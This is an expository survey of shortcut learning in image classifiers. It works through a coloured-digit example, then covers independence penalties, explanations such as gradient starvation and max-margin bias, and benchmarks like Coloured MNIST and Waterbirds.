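# Shortcut learning from label-dependent style, and whether independence penalties can remove it

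## Content, style and a style attribute that predicts the label

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model scores well on its training data by using a rule that nobody intended. Most photographs of cows include grass, so a neural network can label them well by detecting grass, but it then fails on a cow standing on a beach. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, collected many such failures, including a pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals by a metal token on the X-ray and guessed from each hospital's pneumonia rate. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that passes tests on data from the same distribution as the training data but fails on data from a different one.

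Some remedies for shortcut learning penalise statistical dependence between a network's information about what an object is and its information about how the object happens to look, in order to keep the two separate. Whether such a penalty removes a shortcut depends on which kind of independence it enforces and on what "remove" means. A small invented dataset is enough to define both precisely.

### A thousand coloured digits

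Take 1,000 images of handwritten digits, 500 threes and 500 eights, in red or green ink:

| | Red ink | Green ink | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Eight | 25 | 475 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The label is the digit. The *content* of an image is what the label is meant to depend on, here the shape of the strokes. Ink colour is a *style attribute*, or nuisance attribute, because it should not decide the label, even though it predicts it very well in these images. The 950 red threes and green eights are *majority examples*, and the 50 green threes and red eights, whose colours reverse the usual pairing, are *minority examples*. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) uses "majority" and "minority" groups in this sense, while *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues,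 2020) calls the same two kinds of image "bias-aligned" and "bias-conflicting".

Each of the four cells is a group, defined by a label and a style attribute. Annotating the style attribute costs money, and all but one of the correction methods that *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares need these annotations.

Pixels alone don't determine whether a feature, such as shape or colour, is content or style. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, propose that the distribution of content features within a class stays the same across settings, while the distribution of style features may change. Threes have much the same shapes everywhere, but 95% of them could be red in one collection and 5% in another. They concede that the distinction depends on circumstances, and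 wonder whether being grey is an integral part of being an elephant. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, found that very few papers used a causal definition when they called a correlation spurious. Researchers judged instead by whether the correlation was relevant to the task, whether it would generalise, whether a human would use it, or whether it did harm. A claim that a shortcut is gone therefore always depends on someone's decision about what counts as style.

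*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes between spurious correlations, which are properties of the data, and shortcuts, which are properties of a model that relies on them. A spurious correlation may exist in the world (waterbirds spend time near water) or come from how someone collected the images. The table above contains a correlation between digit and ink, but a network trained on it has learned a shortcut only if it relies on that correlation.

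### What a colour-only rule scores

The simplest shortcut is to label every red digit "three" and every green digit "eight", ignoring the strokes. This rule is right on 475 threes and 475 eights, or 95% of the 1,000 images. It also scores 95% on new images with the same proportions, so an ordinary held-out test doesn't reveal the shortcut. If the ink color is random, with 250 images for each combination of digit and color, the rule is right on 500 of 1,000, which is chance. If the pairing is reversed, so that 475 threes are green and 475 eights are red, it scores 5%.

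A change between training and test data in how often each label occurs with each style is a *correlation shift*. Its effect on any classifier follows from three numbers. Let p be the share of images that follow the usual pairing, M the classifier's accuracy on those images and m its accuracy on the exceptions, each averaged over the two digits. If threes and eights stay equally common, and the images within each cell stay the same in kind, then

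accuracy = p · M + (1 − p) · m.

For the colour-only rule, M is 1 and m is 0, so its accuracy equals p. A rule that uses only the strokes has M equal to m, at least when red and green digits differ only in colour, so its accuracy does not depend on p.

Trained networks usually rely partly on content and partly on style. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting birds onto land and water backgrounds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A network they trained in the ordinary way reached 97.3% average test accuracy but only 60.0% on its worst group. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen trained a network to detect glasses on photographs whose image quality was lower when the person wore glasses. Its error rate was 2% on test images with the same pairing and 65% when they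 reversed it.

Ordinary training here means *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), which chooses the network's parameters to minimise the average loss over the training examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where f(xᵢ) is the prediction for image i, yᵢ is its label and ℓ is the penalty for a mismatch. The formula has no term for colour, and the minority examples make up 5% of the average. A perfect shape rule scores 100% on the table and the colour-only rule scores 95%, so the training data contain evidence against the shortcut. (In a toy dataset of stars and moons by Geirhos and colleagues, position in the image always matched the class, so no training example could separate a position rule from a shape rule.) Networks often learn the colour rule despite this evidence, because colour is the easier signal.

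### How much colour and label share

Two variables are independent when knowing one does not change the odds of the other. *Marginal independence* is independence over the whole dataset, ignoring the label. If digit and ink were marginally independent, each cell of the table would hold 0.5 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 250 images.

*Mutual information* measures the distance from that state in bits. Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, give the standard definition: the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, between the actual joint distribution and the one that independence would produce. It is zero exactly when the variables are independent. For the table,

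I(digit; colour) = 0.95 · log₂(0.475 / 0.25) + 0.05 · log₂(0.025 / 0.25) ≈ 0.88 − 0.17 = 0.71 bits.

The same number can be derived more intuitively. Before the ink is known, the two digits are equally likely, which is one bit of uncertainty. Once the ink is known, the only uncertainty is whether the image belongs to the 5% of exceptions. The entropy of a 5% event is −0.05 · log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 · log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.29 bits, so the ink provides 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits of information about the digit. Nam and colleagues define a biased dataset as one where the remaining uncertainty, that of the label given the attribute, is close to zero.

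Colour can predict the label without causing it, since a three painted a different colour is still a three. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) gives a text example in which comments about pizza tend to be positive and comments about sushi negative. The food predicts the sentiment, but swapping one food for the other would not change it.

*Conditional independence given the label* requires a classifier's predictions to be independent of colour among the threes and, separately, among the eights, but allows them to depend on colour over the whole dataset. For example, a classifier that uses the strokes and misclassifies 10% of images regardless of ink colour predicts "three" for 90% of threes and 10% of eights in both red and green, so its predictions are independent of colour given the label. Over the whole dataset, though, it predicts "three" for 430 of the 500 red images and 70 of the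 500 green ones. Its predictions therefore depend heavily on colour marginally, but only because colour is correlated with the digit. The colour-only rule fails both marginal and conditional independence, since even among threes it predicts "three" for every red image and no green one.

### Content code and style code

Before a network predicts a label, it turns the image into a list of numbers, its *representation*. Some methods split this list in two, a *content code* meant for the label and a *style code* meant for the style attribute. For example, *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) uses four numbers, two for each code. One linear classifier predicts the label from the content code, and another predicts the style attribute from the style code. Neither task stops a style attribute such as colour from entering the content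 code. To prevent this, such methods add a *dependence penalty* to the training loss. The penalty grows with the statistical dependence between the two codes, or between a code or prediction and the style attribute itself. Estimating that dependence from a batch of images is a separate problem.

In this dataset, the digit predicts the ink colour correctly 95% of the time, so a content code that identifies the digit shares at least 0.71 bits of information with colour. Funke and colleagues therefore want the code to contain no more information about colour than identifying the digit entails. They measure any excess with *conditional mutual information*, the dependence left between two variables once the value of a third is known. Here, it is the average of the mutual information between the code and colour among threes and that among eights.

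### Three meanings of "removed"

A paper's claim that a method removed the shortcut may mean that the network has a *clean content code*, which holds no information about colour beyond what the digit implies: I(content code; colour | digit) = 0. One can check this by training a second classifier to predict colour from the code, on images where colour is random. If the code is clean, that classifier gets about 50% accuracy.

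The claim may instead concern single images. A network has an *invariant prediction* if changing only the style of an input never changes its prediction. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, write X(z) for the input as it would have been had the style attribute Z taken the value z. They call a predictor f counterfactually invariant if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′, apart from cases of probability zero. Anyone can recolour a digit to check this, but nobody has the X-ray that a different hospital would have taken of the same patient at the same moment. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive independence conditions that an invariant predictor must satisfy and that can be tested on ordinary data.

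The claim most often rests on *stable accuracy*, meaning that the classifier scores as well under correlation shift as it did before the shift. In the formula above, this requires M = m.

A useless classifier can satisfy all of these. If it labels every image "three", its code contains no information about the ink, its prediction stays the same when the ink changes, and its accuracy is 50% under every pairing. A claim that style has been removed therefore means little unless the classifier's accuracy is reported with it.

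A clean content code guarantees stable accuracy under some shifts. If the code has the same distribution for red and green threes, any classifier that sees only the code is equally accurate on both, and the same holds for eights. Its overall accuracy therefore stays the same if only the proportions of red and green within each digit change, and threes and eights remain equally common.

The converse is false, because a classifier's accuracy can be stable even when its content code still encodes style. Müller and Berens trained networks to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9 on data in which 95% of the images paired low digits with thin strokes and high digits with thick ones. One remedy they tried was to rebalance the data by drawing the rare combinations more often, until digit and stroke width were less correlated. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a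 random positive example above a random negative one. On test data with the pairing inverted, the ERM network had an AUROC of 88%. The rebalanced network had 97%, the same as it had on test data with no correlation, so the shortcut was gone by the standard of stable accuracy. Yet a nearest-neighbour classifier could still predict stroke width from the rebalanced network's content code with 84% accuracy, compared with 80% for the ERM network, on test data where chance is 50%.

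This is possible because the content code had two dimensions, and a linear classifier with two classes uses only one direction in that plane. Style can lie in the other direction without affecting the classifier, but a new classifier trained on the same code could still use it. The result also counts against a proposal by Funke and colleagues to use performance under correlation shift as a measure of how well a network has separated its attributes. Performance can stay stable while style remains in the content code, so stability is weaker evidence of separation than it seems.

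A classifier's predictions can also be invariant without its accuracy being stable. Suppose a careful writer produced the red threes and a hasty one produced the green threes. A classifier that ignores ink color may get 99% of the red threes right but only 80% of the green ones. Its accuracy then drops as green threes become more common, even though changing the ink color never changes its predictions. Real datasets can have this problem. In their study of overparameterization, Sagawa and colleagues note that groups can differ in more than label and attribute, for example in how many wrong labels they contain. Veitch and colleagues' theorem connecting invariance to performance under shift assumes a causal structure in which no hidden factor, such as the writer, affects both the ink color and the strokes.

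An output can be independent of an attribute without being invariant to it. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) gives an example in which the attribute and a hidden variable are independent fair coin flips, and the output is 1 exactly when the two differ. The output is independent of the attribute because it is 1 half the time whatever the attribute is. But changing the attribute while the hidden variable stays fixed always flips the output.

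The digits give a less extreme example. Suppose 20% of the images in each cell are faint, and half of those slant left and half slant right. A classifier gets every clear digit right, but gets a faint digit right only if it is red and slants left or green and slants right. The classifier is 90% accurate in each of the four cells, and its answers are independent of colour within each class. If its content code is just its answer, so is the code. Yet repainting the images in the other colour changes the answer for every faint one, which is 20% of all images.

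Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independence conditions guarantees any minimum probability that a prediction stays the same when the style changes. A classifier that combines ink and slant in this way is contrived, and Veitch and colleagues report that enforcing the right independence condition brought predictors close to invariance in their experiments on text. That is encouraging evidence about those models, but the independence condition itself does not guarantee the result, so repainting the images is the better test where it is possible.

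## Why networks learn the style attribute when the content would suffice

A network trained on the red and green digits may rely on colour because colour improves its predictions, or it may do so even though the strokes alone would be enough to predict every label correctly. Both are shortcuts, but they have different causes and remedies.

### Noisy content and sufficient content

Suppose an annotator records the wrong label for 25% of the digits, and the ink colour matches the recorded label 95% of the time. Someone who reads every digit correctly then agrees with only 75% of the recorded labels. When the strokes and the ink indicate different labels, the odds are 19 to 3 that the ink matches the recorded one. The rule with the lowest error therefore follows the ink and ignores the strokes, and a larger training set or a better optimiser only brings a network closer to that rule. The Coloured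 MNIST benchmark contains this kind of label noise.

In many recognition tasks, however, the content determines the label and the style attribute adds no information. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, give the example of CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs in which hair colour is correlated with gender. The hair determines whether the label is "blond", so the lowest-error rule uses only the hair and works equally well after any correlation shift, but networks trained by ERM still rely on gender.

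An ideal learner would not make this mistake, so the cause must lie in how networks learn. *Chroma-VAE* (Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) reports that Geirhos and colleagues traced shortcuts to a model's *inductive biases*, the combined effect of training objective, optimisation algorithm, architecture and dataset on which patterns it learns. Between 2020 and 2023, researchers proposed several more specific explanations. Their image experiments used networks that are small by current standards, such as ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121.

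### One step of gradient descent

The simplest case describes each image with two numbers, a content feature and a style feature. Let the label y be +1 for a three and −1 for an eight. The content feature equals y in every image. The style feature equals 2y in 95% of images and −2y in the other 5%. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and uses the score's sign as its prediction. Its loss on one example is ln(1 + e^(−margin)), where the *margin* is y times the score and is positive exactly when the prediction is right.

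Each step of gradient descent changes a weight by the step size times the average of y · feature / (1 + e^margin). If both weights start at zero, every margin is 0 and every example's factor 1 / (1 + e^margin) is 0.5. The two averages are

content: 0.5 · 1 = 0.5

style: 0.5 · (0.95 · 2 − 0.05 · 2) = 0.9.

With a step size of 1, these are the new weights. The style feature has size 2, so style contributes 0.9 · 2 = 1.8 to the score and content contributes 0.5. Majority examples have a margin of 0.5 + 1.8 = 2.3. Minority examples have a margin of 0.5 − 1.8 = −1.3, so the classifier misclassifies all of them, just as the colour-only rule does.

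The size of the style feature affects both the gradient and the contribution the feature makes when multiplied by its weight. If the style feature were ±1, its contribution would be 0.45, and the model would classify the minority examples correctly from the first step. At 95% agreement, style outweighs content after one step if its size exceeds about 1.05.

Further training reverses the result, though slowly:

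| Steps | Content contribution | Style contribution | Minority margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.80 | −1.30 |
| 6 | 0.99 | 2.18 | −1.19 |
| 22 | 1.94 | 1.89 | 0.05 |
| 1,000,000 | about 13 | 1.47 | about 11.5 |

The style weight rises until step 6, while the majority examples push it up harder than the minority examples push it down. The minority examples become correct at step 22. The style contribution then settles at ½ · ln(0.95 / 0.05) ≈ 1.47, where the two groups' pushes cancel. The content contribution keeps growing, but only logarithmically.

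After 22 steps, the classifier's accuracy on these four kinds of example is stable, but its scores still depend on ink. At that point, it would again misclassify the minority examples if the inks were 10% more vivid than those in training.

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied a dataset of this form and called the effect a *statistical skew*. They proved that the ratio of style's contribution to content's shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time, and that it shrinks more slowly when the correlation is stronger. The network learns the correlation in its first updates, and the gradients are tiny by the time later updates could undo it.

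To isolate this effect in neural networks, researchers took a dataset with equal numbers of majority and minority images and copied the majority images until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Copying adds no new images, so only the proportions changed. Networks trained on the enlarged dataset relied more on style, for both digits and photographs.

### Gradient starvation

After the first step in the example, a majority example's factor has fallen from 0.5 to 0.09. The next update to the content weight is 0.13, but it would be 0.38 if the images had no colour. The network already predicts most examples correctly from colour, so those examples contribute little to learning the strokes.

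Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues formalised this effect, which an earlier paper had named, in *Gradient Starvation* (2020). They assign each feature a strength s, which reflects how prominent it is in the untrained network's response to the data, and a response z*, which measures how much the fully trained network uses it. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if strengthening feature 1 lowers the response to feature 2 (dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0). They prove that this happens when feature 1 is the stronger of two weakly coupled features. The proof assumes two classes and an extremely wide network, whose output is approximately linear in its parameters.

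Their remedy, *spectral decoupling*, replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large scores, (λ/2) · score². In their linearised model, this removes the coupling between features completely. On CelebA, it raised accuracy on the worst-performing group, blond men, from 40% to 83% but lowered average accuracy from 95% to 92%.

Spectral decoupling doesn't remove the style attribute from the network. When Pezeshki and colleagues erased the shapes from coloured digits and left only the colour, the network trained with spectral decoupling followed colour as closely as the ERM network did. It had also learned shape, and its predictions followed shape when both were present. The method can therefore improve accuracy under correlation shift, but it gives no reason to expect a representation that encodes content without style.

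Starvation also doesn't fully explain why networks fail to learn the content. The minority examples keep large gradients until the network classifies them correctly. In the two-feature example, they are 5% of the data but supply 31% of the update to the content weight after the first step. The network there can classify them correctly only by using the content, but real images contain thousands of other numbers it could use instead.

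### Memorising the exceptions

To show the effect of inputs unrelated to the label, Puli and colleagues gave each example 298 random numbers. Each example also had a content feature that always equals the label and a style feature of size 10 that agrees with the label 90% of the time. Logistic regression trained on 1,000 such examples classified all of them correctly, but it scored below 40% on new data with the pairing of style and label reversed, even after 50,000 passes through the training set. On new examples, it was about 90% accurate when style agreed with the label and about 30% accurate when it did not.

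The classifier had used style for the majority examples and memorised the minority examples by their random numbers. In 298 dimensions, the dot product of a random vector with itself is about 298, while its dot product with another random vector is typically about 17 in magnitude. Weights built from one minority example's random numbers therefore raise that example's margin far more than they change any other's. These weights don't help with a new minority example, which has different random numbers, so the classifier relies on style to label it.

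Gradient descent arrives at this solution because, under the logistic loss, the weights converge in direction to the *max-margin* solution whenever some linear rule can classify every training example correctly. The max-margin solution is the smallest set of weights that gives every example a margin of at least 1. Relying on style keeps the weights small, because a feature of size 10 needs only a small weight and memorising a few exceptions adds little to the total. Puli and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the max-margin solution relies more on style than on content when there are few minority examples, many random dimensions and a large enough style feature. Their classifier had 300 weights and 1,000 training examples, so the failure does not require more parameters than data.

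This also explains why the outcome differs in the two-feature example, where the max-margin solution ignores style because the classifier has no way to memorise the exceptions.

Nagarajan and colleagues describe a related cause, the *geometric skew*, which can arise without pure noise. They turned digit images into many random features, from which a linear classifier could separate the classes by shape. The more training images they used, the larger the weights had to be to give every image a margin of at least 1. Fitting a small minority of the images by shape therefore takes much smaller weights than fitting the whole dataset, so the solution with the smallest weights uses colour for the majority and modest shape weights for the exceptions.

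Let r be the size of the shape weights needed for the minority alone, divided by the size needed for all images. For a style feature of ±1, the style weight provably lies between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1. If r is 1, the style weight cannot exceed zero. If r is 0.04, it is at least 0.6, so changing the ink lowers the margin of a majority image by at least 1.2, which is enough to misclassify an image with a margin of 1. The paper that proves these bounds reports that the shape weights grow but does not explain why. Puli and colleagues add that a positive style weight doesn't by itself imply failure, and they give an example with such a weight and 100% test accuracy.

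If unequal margins cause the problem, equalising them should help. Content can give every example the same margin, whereas any use of style makes majority and minority margins differ. Puli and colleagues prove that in their linear task, with fewer weights than examples, a classifier with equal margins on all training examples uses only the content. They also tested four losses that rise again once a margin becomes too large. When they used group labels to choose settings, worst-group accuracy rose from 71% under ERM to between 76% and 81% on Waterbirds, and from 73% to between 79% and 83% on CelebA. Each figure is an average of only two runs.

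One of the four losses is spectral decoupling, so its success supports both the starvation and margin accounts. Puli and colleagues favour the margin account because spectral decoupling also works in their linear task, where a key assumption of the starvation proof fails. The size of the benefit is less certain than its direction. On CelebA, spectral decoupling reached a worst-group accuracy of 83% in Pezeshki and colleagues' experiments and 81% in Puli and colleagues', but the ERM baselines were 40% and 73%. Puli and colleagues found that the choice of learning rate and weight penalty alone could change ERM's worst-group accuracy on CelebA by more than 20 percentage points, so a large reported gain may be due in large part to a weak baseline.

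### Simple features

In the examples so far, colour and shape are single numbers that are equally easy to read. In real images, recognising a digit's shape takes much more computation than recognising its ink colour. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as that feature allows. A simple feature needs one piece, a single threshold, while a feature whose values alternate between the two classes in seven bands needs six.

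In one dataset built by Shah and colleagues, a simple feature predicts the label with 95% accuracy and each of many seven-band features predicts it perfectly. The colour-only and shape rules have the same two accuracies on the thousand digits. Networks with one or two hidden layers reached only 94–95% on test data. Their accuracy fell to chance when the simple feature was shuffled across examples, so they had not learned to use the seven-band features. The same networks reached 100% when the simple feature was removed, which shows that they could learn to use the others. A search over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight penalty did not help.

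In another of their datasets, every car had a handwritten 0 above it and every truck had a handwritten 1. Four standard image networks classified the images by the digits alone, and replacing the vehicles at random did not change their predictions. A network trained only on the vehicles reached 95% accuracy.

Puli and colleagues object that simplicity bias describes only the early part of training and cannot explain why networks don't learn the better feature later. The objection applies to Shah and colleagues' theorem, which covers only a limited number of updates in a network with one hidden layer. It applies less well to their experiments, where the networks in the 95% case reached training accuracies of 98–99.9%, more than the simple feature alone allows, without learning the general rule. They had probably memorised many of the exceptions, as in the margin account.

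Simplicity cannot be the whole explanation, since Puli and colleagues' style and content features are equally simple by this definition. Simplicity is also hard to measure outside constructed datasets. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier demonstrations used partly synthetic data because the field had no general definition of a feature. They give a definition for networks with one hidden layer. Shah and colleagues only hypothesise that the misleading features in real data are the simple ones.

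### Availability against predictivity

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate two properties that Pezeshki and colleagues' notion of strength combines. *Predictivity* is how often a feature alone gives the right label, and *availability* is how easily a network can extract that feature. Hermann and colleagues varied availability mainly by amplification, which multiplies a feature by a constant before mixing it into the input. They also varied it by burying a feature under layers of random nonlinear transformations.

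Their content feature predicted the class correctly 90% of the time and correlated with the style feature within each class, so even an ideal classifier would sometimes use style. They therefore computed the ideal classifier's reliance on style and subtracted it from the network's. The difference, *shortcut bias*, ranges from −1 to 1.

When the features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied on it even when it was less predictive, for example at 64 times the amplification and 85% predictivity. Deeper networks had more shortcut bias. Linear models had little, but a single hidden layer with a standard nonlinearity was enough to produce it.

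In their theory for wide networks with one hidden layer, a feature's influence depends on its amplification multiplied by the distance of its class averages from zero, which increases with predictivity. The feature with the larger product has more influence. For predictivities of 85% and 90%, the less predictive feature dominates once its amplification is about 1.24 times that of the other. The derivation relies on several approximations, and it predicts the direction of the bias but not its size in practice.

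Differences between the datasets can explain why this result for linear models differs from that of Puli and colleagues, whose linear classifier failed badly. Hermann and colleagues' classes overlap, so no linear rule classifies every example correctly and the lowest-loss weights are finite. If a feature becomes 64 times larger, its best weight becomes 64 times smaller and the predictions stay the same. Their inputs also contain no random dimensions that a model could use to memorise exceptions. In Puli and colleagues' data, a perfect linear rule exists and training selects the smallest weights that achieve it, so the scale of a feature affects the predictions.

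Availability also affects what networks learn from photographs. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a common image network, on versions of Waterbirds in which the bird was 99% predictive and the background's predictivity varied. As the background became more predictive, the network's accuracy on birds against the unusual background fell much faster than an ideal classifier's would. Accuracy improved when they enlarged the bird, or removed patches or colour from the background. In simpler images of a coloured circle and a coloured square, the network relied on whichever shape was larger, even when that shape was somewhat less predictive.

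### Limited capacity

A small network or a narrow layer can't keep everything in the input, and it often keeps the style. Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021), in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, used this to find shortcuts. They added a small coloured line or a faint noise pattern to 30% of the photographs in each class, then trained a tiny network and a large one to classify them. From the tiny network's confidence in the correct label, they could tell with 90–92% accuracy whether an image contained the added cue. The large network's confidence gave 70%, which is the score for answering "no cue" every time. A network that fits every training image is confident about all of them, so its confidence doesn't show which ones were easy.

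Yang and colleagues put a blue square on 90% of the CelebA photographs with blond hair and trained classifiers whose last hidden layer had 4, 32 or 128 units. The smaller the layer, the more the classifier concentrated on the square. A second network, trained to reconstruct the photographs from a classifier's hidden layer, reproduced the square sharply and the faces poorly. Yang and colleagues conclude that networks favour shortcuts because they are the most compact information that predicts the label. Making a content code smaller therefore doesn't keep style out of it. Making it larger doesn't either, since the classifiers with larger layers still encoded the square along with other parts of the photograph.

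## Datasets built with a known correlation between label and style

To measure how much a network relies on style, researchers test it on images in which label and style are paired differently than in training. A *balanced test set* contains every combination of label and style equally often, so style doesn't predict the label. An *inverted test set* reverses the training pairing, so if most threes were red in training, most are green in the test. With two equally common classes, a classifier that has learned nothing scores about 50% on either set. A score far below 50% on an inverted set is therefore evidence of a shortcut.

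*Worst-group accuracy* is a classifier's accuracy on the combination of label and style it handles worst, such as green threes. If the distribution of images within each group stays the same, a change in the correlation between label and style cannot bring overall accuracy below worst-group accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues therefore use the worst group to cover every such change.

### Two datasets called Coloured MNIST

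MNIST is a standard collection of greyscale handwritten digits. Researchers have coloured it in two ways that are easy to confuse. In the binary version, colour predicts the recorded label better than shape does, while in the ten-class version shape alone is enough to predict the label.

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky and colleagues (2019) built the binary version. They assigned the digits 0–4 to class 0 and 5–9 to class 1, and flipped 25% of the labels at random. They then coloured class 1 red and class 0 green, but reversed the colour in 20% of the images in one training set, 10% in a second and 90% in the test set.

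Colour matches the recorded label 85% of the time on average across the two training sets, but only 10% of the time in the test set. Shape matches it 75% of the time in all three sets. As with the mislabelled digits described earlier, the rule with the lowest training error therefore follows colour. An ERM network scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% on the test set, close to the 85% and 10% of a colour-only rule. Its training score probably exceeds 85% because it memorised some labels, since no rule based on digit and colour can do better than 85%. A network given only greyscale images scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% on the test set, just below the 75% limit for a rule based on shape.

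The 17.1% is therefore not evidence of a flaw in how networks learn. To do well on the test set, a method has to give up about ten points of training accuracy. The only thing in the training data that justifies this is that colour is more reliable in one training set than in the other, while shape is equally reliable in both. Arjovsky and colleagues' own method uses this difference by searching for a representation on which the same classifier is optimal in every training set. It scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% on the test set.

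In the ten-class version the labels are correct, and each digit has its own usual colour. Nam and colleagues varied the share of training images with the usual colour and tested an ERM network on a balanced set, in which every digit appears equally often in every colour:

| Training images with the usual colour | Accuracy on the balanced test | Accuracy on the exceptions alone |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77.6% | 75.2% |
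| 98% | 62.3% | 58.1% |
| 99% | 50.3% | 44.8% |
| 99.5% | 35.3% | 28.2% |

Exceptions make up nine tenths of the balanced set, so the accuracy on images with the usual colour can be calculated from the two columns. In the first row it is (77.6 − 0.9 × 75.2) / 0.1, or a little over 99%, and it stays near 100% in every row. A stronger correlation therefore lowers accuracy only on the exceptions. Even in the last row the network does not rely on colour alone, since it gets some exceptions right and a colour-only rule would get them all wrong.

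Few training images in these datasets break the correlation. *CosFairNet* (2024) reports that in a coloured-digit dataset with 55,000 training images, 2,449 break it in the nominal 5% version and 249 in the 0.5% version. Each of the ten digits has one usual colour out of ten, which leaves 90 unusual pairs, so the 0.5% version averages fewer than three images per unusual pair.

In one control, the same kind of network scored 96.4% after training on digits whose colour was random, so it can learn shape well enough. In a second control, Nam and colleagues swapped the two attributes at 99% correlation, training the network to predict the colour while the digit served as the nuisance attribute. It scored 99.97%, against 100% without any correlation. A strong correlation therefore isn't enough to make a network rely on the nuisance attribute, which also has to be easier to learn than the content.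 This agrees with Hermann and colleagues' results on availability.

The order of learning also matched the two-feature example. The loss on the exceptions rose at first and began to fall only when the loss on the majority was close to zero. Nam and colleagues found the same pattern with photographs. When they paired each of ten object classes with its own type of image corruption, accuracy on a balanced test fell from 80.0% without correlation to 45.2% at 95% correlation and 17.9% at 99.5%.

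### Colours without clear exceptions

Some ten-class versions set the strength of the correlation by how much the colours vary, rather than by a fixed share of exceptions. *Learning Not to Learn* (2018) and *REPAIR* (Li and Vasconcelos, 2019) give each digit a mean colour and draw each training image's colour from a normal distribution around it. The narrower the distribution, the more reliably colour identifies the digit. Li and Vasconcelos measure the strength of the link as the mutual information between colour and label divided by the entropy of the label, which runs from 0 to 1. The thousand red and green digits would score 0.71. At the strongest settings, their network's accuracy on greyscale digits fell almost to chance (10%), while its accuracy on coloured test digits stayed high.

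Dagaev and colleagues used this design with a standard deviation of 0.1. They compared a high-capacity network, ResNet-56, with a linear classifier, and averaged each result over ten runs:

| Classifier | Training digits | Accuracy on coloured digits | Accuracy on ordinary digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 | Coloured | 0.999 | 0.384 |
| ResNet-56 | Ordinary | 0.969 | 0.996 |
| Linear | Coloured | 0.970 | 0.617 |
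| Linear | Ordinary | 0.899 | 0.908 |

Ordinary digits are greyscale, so the drop from 0.999 to 0.384 could come from reliance on colour or simply from unfamiliar ink. The second row makes unfamiliar ink an unlikely explanation, because the same architecture lost less than three points when trained on ordinary digits and tested on coloured ones. The size of the drop is less certain, since the standard deviation across runs was 0.128.

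The linear classifier lost less than the large network did, which fits Hermann and colleagues' finding that linear models have little shortcut bias. It also means that extra capacity does not protect a model against shortcut learning.

A similar experiment by Dagaev and colleagues is harder to interpret. They repainted photographs from 200 classes so that each class had its own texture. A large network trained on these images scored 0.880 on new repainted images and 0.005 on ordinary photographs, which is exactly chance. But a network trained on ordinary photographs also dropped, from 0.414 on ordinary photographs to 0.022 on repainted ones. The change in appearance greatly lowers accuracy even without the texture shortcut, so the shortcut can't be the only cause of the 0.005 score.

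In *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in a Target Domain by Generalizing Basic Visual Factors*, Saranrittichai, Mummadi and colleagues use training sets in which the correlation between label and style has no exceptions. For example, each kind of fruit has a single colour. Such data lack *overlap*, the condition that every label sometimes occurs with every style. As in Geirhos and colleagues' images of stars and moons, no training example can distinguish the shortcut from the intended rule. Saranrittichai and colleagues supply the missing evidence with a second, easily generated dataset that contains all combinations of shape, colour, texture, lightness and background.

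Researchers have built related tests from Morpho-MNIST digits, chest X-rays, retinal scans and a pair of MNIST collections with label-dependent colours.

### Waterbirds

In Waterbirds, the style is the background. Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of photographs labelled by species, classed seabirds and waterfowl as waterbirds and the rest as landbirds, and pasted them onto photographs of water (oceans and lakes) or land (forests). In the training set, 95% of each class has the matching background. In the validation and test sets, only half does, because a 95% pairing would have left too few mismatched images to measure accuracy on them.

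This makes the reported averages easy to misread. Sagawa and colleagues weight the groups by their share of the training set when they compute average accuracy, so their 97.3% for ERM is an estimate for images with the training correlation. It is not the share of test images that the network got right. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports both weightings for its own ERM networks, on Waterbirds and on the CelebA photographs:

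| Dataset | Groups weighted as in training | Groups weighted equally | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 98.1% | 88.1% | 70.7% |
| CelebA | 95.3% | 81.2% | 44.9% |

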